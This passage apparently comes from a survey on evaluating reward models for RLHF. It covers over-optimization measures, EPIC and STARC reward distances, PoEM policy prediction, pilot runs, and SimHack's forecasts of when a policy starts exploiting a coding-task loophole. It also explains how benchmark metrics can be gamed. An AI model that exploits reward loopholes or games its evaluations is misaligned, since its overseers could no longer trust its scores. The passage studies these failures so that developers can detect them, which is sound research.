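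They also tried giving less weight to items whose answers the policy was unlikely to write, which didn't consistently help. Their theory shows that errors on sufficiently rare answers have little effect, but how rare the answers must be depends heavily on the length of training. Suppose the feature vectors have length 1 and the reward error is 1. To guarantee that the error shifts at most 5% of the policy's probability, the affected answers must start with a combined probability below about five in a million for one unit of training time, and below two in ten billion for two units. A flaw that is rare at first could therefore become common in a long training run.

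### Benchmarks designed around over-optimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, start from a direct measurement of over-optimization. They sampled 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and used best-of-n to trace how reward changes with distance from the original policy. If f is the fitted curve for the true reward and g the one for the reward model under test, the degree of over-optimization is

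γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f).

A γ near zero means the reward model tracks the true reward closely. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that predicts it with fewer calls. They compared 16 benchmark designs using 14 reward models. The table shows how much of the variation in γ some of these designs explained, with correctness as the true reward and a mathematics model as the policy.

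| Right answer | Wrong answers | Variation in γ explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One, from an unaligned GPT-4 (as in *RewardBench*) | 3% |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 21% |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 92% |
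| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The first finding is that right and wrong answers should differ as little as possible apart from correctness. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate many pairs by length alone. Two further findings are that several comparisons per problem work better than one, and that the answers should come from many different models, since restyling a single answer adds little variety.

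γ predicted best-of-64 results on the same 500 problems, which is unsurprising because γ comes from the same kind of selection. Its link with PPO results (r² above 0.7) is better evidence. Outside mathematics, the researchers tested their design only with best-of-16 and nine reward models. The design predicted coding results better than existing benchmarks did. For safety, the r² was not significant, although the Spearman correlation was above 0.6.

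Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to match γ. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while a design that matched γ less well explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. They suggest that PPO needs stable scores more than a strict ranking. With 14 reward models, the difference between 74% and 83% could easily be chance, and choosing the best of 16 designs using the same 14 models makes that design look better than it is. But the warning makes sense even without these figures, since γ measures best-of-n and may not capture what matters for another method.

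### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to compare a learned reward function directly with the true one. The average squared difference is a poor measure because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards are tiny, two functions can be almost identical by this measure yet rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance to avoid this. It first removes potential shaping, a kind of bonus that can't change the best policy, such as points for approaching a goal that the system loses again when it moves away. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions:

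EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the functions are equivalent and 1 if they are exact opposites. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, removing shaping amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score, so ρ is essentially the within-prompt correlation. A judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 is at a distance of 0.60 from the reference labels, and a correlation of 0.70 gives a distance of 0.39.

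Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimizing the learned reward function is at most

16 × K × S × EPIC distance / (1 − discount factor),

where S is the typical size of the true reward. K must be large enough that the two optimal policies do nothing more than K times as often as the test data do. If the policy always gives an answer that makes up 0.1% of the test data, K is 1,000. With S = 1 and no future steps to discount, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an EPIC distance below 0.000006, which means a correlation within about one part in ten billion of 1.

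The choice of test data also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues tested learned reward functions in a simulated maze, along with Mirage, a reward function they designed to produce a misleading score. Mirage matches the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

| Reward function | Distance on random movement | Distance on expert movement | Distance on a mixture | True return after training |
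|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A developer who measured distance only on random movement, or only on expert movement, would pick Mirage and get a terrible policy. Mixing the two reveals the problem, because the expert moves often get the agent around the wall and the random moves then lead it away from the goal. However, testing on unusual data has its own drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

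Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance also ignores differences that average out over the possible results of an action, and it rescales each reward function before comparing them. Suppose the learned reward function rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1. Switching from policy 1 to policy 2 then loses at most

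U × (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst) × distance,

where U is a constant. For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case. EPIC has no guarantee of this form, because its bound depends on the size of individual rewards, which can be large even when all policies do about equally well.

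In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 when it should have been 0, while the estimate for a reward function and its opposite was 1.71. The estimates still put the two pairs in the right order, but a developer couldn't use such figures in a regret bound.

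Both distances require the true reward, which is the main obstacle to using them. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a good substitute once, for example from a large human dataset. If the substitute is within 0.10 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.05 of the substitute, the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward. But verifying the 0.10 requires some access to the true reward. Neither paper tested its distance on language models.

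### Predicting the trained policy with PoEM

Developers who have already trained several policies from the same starting model can use them to predict the result of training on a new reward. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, base their method on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, its best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

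π₀(y) × (π₁(y)/π₀(y))^α₁ × (π₂(y)/π₀(y))^α₂ × …

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, one trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If each old reward has a weight of 0.5, the predicted probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38.

To find the weights, the developer scores a small set of answers with the new reward, then regresses those scores on how much more or less likely each trained policy makes each answer. Coverage is the share of the variation in scores that the regression explains on held-out answers. The developer then generates text by combining the policies one token at a time, which only approximates the formula.

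Hamidieh and colleagues tested 32 weighted sums of simple rewards for features such as formality and vocabulary diversity. PoEM's median error was 28% of the reward gain from actual training, while a second training run with a different random seed differed from the first by 12%. For combinations of learned reward models, the median errors were 5% and 7%, though there were only 11 combinations.

Policies are harder to predict for new rewards that aren't combinations of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues count a prediction as a failure if it achieves less than half of the real reward gain and is no closer to the trained policy than the starting model is. Predictions failed in 3 of 23 cases with high coverage and 15 of 27 with low coverage. In the most practical test, the researchers used five policies trained on small reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter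 reward model from the same family. The prediction matched the reward gain and was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was.

These tests mostly measure gains in the new reward, which is a proxy when it comes from a reward model, so PoEM's selection regret is unknown. To choose between reward models, a developer would have to generate answers from each predicted policy and judge them independently. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that training may exploit rare answers missing from the small set of scored answers, so PoEM could miss over-optimization even when coverage is high. Their language policies were also small, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters.

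### Small pilot runs

Frick and colleagues consider a full training run with each reward model the gold standard for evaluation, but prohibitively expensive. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also describes direct evaluation as often infeasible. A developer can instead train for fewer steps or use a smaller policy. The runs should differ only in the reward model, as they did in the experiment with Arena voters.

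Short training runs can be misleading. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made eight altered versions of a reward model, changing how much each rewarded features such as headers and lists, and trained six policies with each version. They excluded two versions that made answers run to the length limit and ranked the other six by the gap between proxy and true reward. The rankings after about 25 steps and after 200 steps had a correlation of −0.77. A developer who stopped after 30 steps would have tended to keep the wrong versions.

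Six items is a small number for a rank correlation, but a similar reversal happened in a replication and with a different training algorithm. The late increases in the gap were largest where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, which happened when the altered reward model gave headers a lower reward. Three real upgrades, trained on more data or from a different base model, kept their order up to step 200. This is encouraging, though three items would keep their order by chance one time in six.

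Wang and colleagues can also forecast the start of training without any pilot run. For a change Δr in the reward model's scores and some feature f of an answer, such as its length,

change in f ≈ κ × the average within-prompt covariance of f and Δr,

where κ depends on the training set-up. If the new reward model raises the scores of the longer answers to each prompt, answers will get longer. The forecast needs about 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, scored by both reward models. It predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecasts agreed across the six policies. Used with the gap between proxy and true reward in place of f, it ranked the six versions almost perfectly for the first 30 steps, with a correlation of 0.94, and then failed for the same reason as the short runs.

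Correlation alone can't predict the speed of early training because the formula uses covariance, which is correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of both quantities. A reward model with low reward variance (scores that hardly differ across the policy's likely answers) therefore gives slow progress even if it ranks those answers well. Algorithms that divide the scores by their standard deviation largely remove this effect.

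The other way to save money is to use a smaller policy. Ma and colleagues used a very small one so that any improvement would come from the reward model instead of the policy's own ability. But a small policy may not find the flaws that a large one would exploit, and they didn't check whether a larger policy would give the same ranking.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did test predictions across model sizes, but for a different decision. They varied training settings, such as problem order, in coding tasks with a known loophole. They wanted to predict when reward hacking begins, defined as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploit the loophole. Using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they fitted a simulator of how exploiting the loophole on one problem makes it more likely on others. They then predicted the onset for eight settings with a 4-billion-parameter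 model.

The simulator's ranking of the settings had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one, and its median error was 11%. Five real runs of the large model in each setting predicted five other runs less accurately, with a correlation of 0.67 and an error of 24%. Repeated runs vary so much that even a full-size pilot can put the settings in the wrong order. The simulator also found orderings of the problems that, in real runs, nearly doubled the number of steps before hacking took over. But it needs a detector for the hack, so it can't be used to predict one that nobody has thought of.

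Gleave and colleagues object more generally to judging a reward function by a trained policy. Training may fail for reasons unrelated to the reward function, so a good reward function can produce a bad policy. A policy can also perform well when the reward function is wrong. Suppose the user ranks three options A, B, C, but the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly chooses A, but if A later becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the worst option. A pilot run should therefore include prompts on which the policy's usual best answer isn't possible, such as questions it can't answer truthfully.

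### Why keep accuracy

Accuracy is still much easier to measure than most of these alternatives. Scoring four answers to each of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* takes about 7,500 model calls, about a seventieth of the number needed to measure γ. Accuracy requires only labels for which answer is better, whereas EPIC and STARC require true scores. Because accuracy doesn't depend on the policy, developers can compare their results with published ones.

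Held-out accuracy is also useful for diagnosis. A reward model with good overall accuracy but poor accuracy on mathematics probably needs better mathematics data, and a sudden drop after retraining suggests a bug. PoEM or a pilot run might show that the policy is worse without showing which examples to look at. In their slides, Wen and colleagues describe accuracy as "useful but limited", which seems right for a first filter.

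Pairwise accuracy also has a theoretical limit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee small regret in true reward, since comparisons don't record how much better an answer is. Labeling a sample of the largest differences would help, at some extra cost.

### When the new metric becomes a target

Any metric that decides which reward models people use will influence how developers build them. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, suspect that recent gains on standard reward-model benchmarks partly reflect overfitting. A replacement for accuracy would face the same risk of overfitting once leaderboards adopted it.

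Harm-aware accuracy is especially easy to game, because an item passes whenever every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose a reward model detects the policy's writing style and gives all its answers a 1 and everything else a 0. If the test answers come from other models, they all score 0, so every item passes even though the reward model orders no pair correctly. The reward model would also be useless for training, since all the policy's answers get the same score. Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside the harm-aware version would expose this.

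Other metrics can also be gamed, though less obviously. A developer could raise a reward model's weakest-category score by training it on the benchmark's categories, or pass a check on its reasons by training it to imitate the model that wrote the reference explanations. A reward model would score better on PoEM's coverage if it ignored everything the existing policies hadn't already learned.

How much a new metric degrades depends on how hard people optimize for it. Using it to choose the best of ten finished reward models mostly inflates the winner's score, which developers can correct by retesting on fresh items. If they train reward models to score well on the metric, it can stop predicting policy quality, and new items of the same kind would not reveal that. The safest check is a measurement that played no part in training or choosing the model, such as human ratings of the final policy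 on new prompts. This check stays informative only if developers don't keep repeating it until they get a result they like.

### Matching metrics to decisions

The table lists a suggested metric for each decision. For training, it makes sense to filter reward models by accuracy first and then use pilot runs to compare the few that remain. Accuracy is most useful for rejecting poor candidates, and pilot runs take too much compute for a long list.

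| Decision | Metric | Policy and data to measure it on | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a threshold | Net benefit at the real cost ratio | Traffic like the deployed system's, with a realistic share of harmful requests | Nobody knows the costs exactly; rare harmful cases make the miss rate uncertain |
| Picking one of several answers | Recovery, with within-prompt correlation as a guide | Several answers per prompt from the deployed policy, at the n it will use | Tied scores; obviously bad answers in the test set inflate the result |
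| Choosing a model, checkpoint or prompt | Difference in quality between the finalists, question by question | Fresh questions that played no part in tuning or selection | Too few questions to separate close candidates; a judge biased towards one model |
| Training: rejecting poor reward models | Ranking accuracy, with harm-aware accuracy as a supplement | Answers from many models that differ mainly in quality, plus samples from the starting policy | Weak among similar reward models; harm-aware accuracy is easy to game |
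| Training: choosing among the finalists | True quality after a pilot run, averaged over repeated runs | The intended policy or a close relative, with the same prompts and algorithm | Short runs can reverse the order; small policies may miss flaws that large ones exploit |
| Training: deciding when to stop | True quality of recent answers, tracked with KL divergence | The current policy's answers, judged by something it isn't training on | The judge may share the reward model's errors; infrequent checks notice a decline late |
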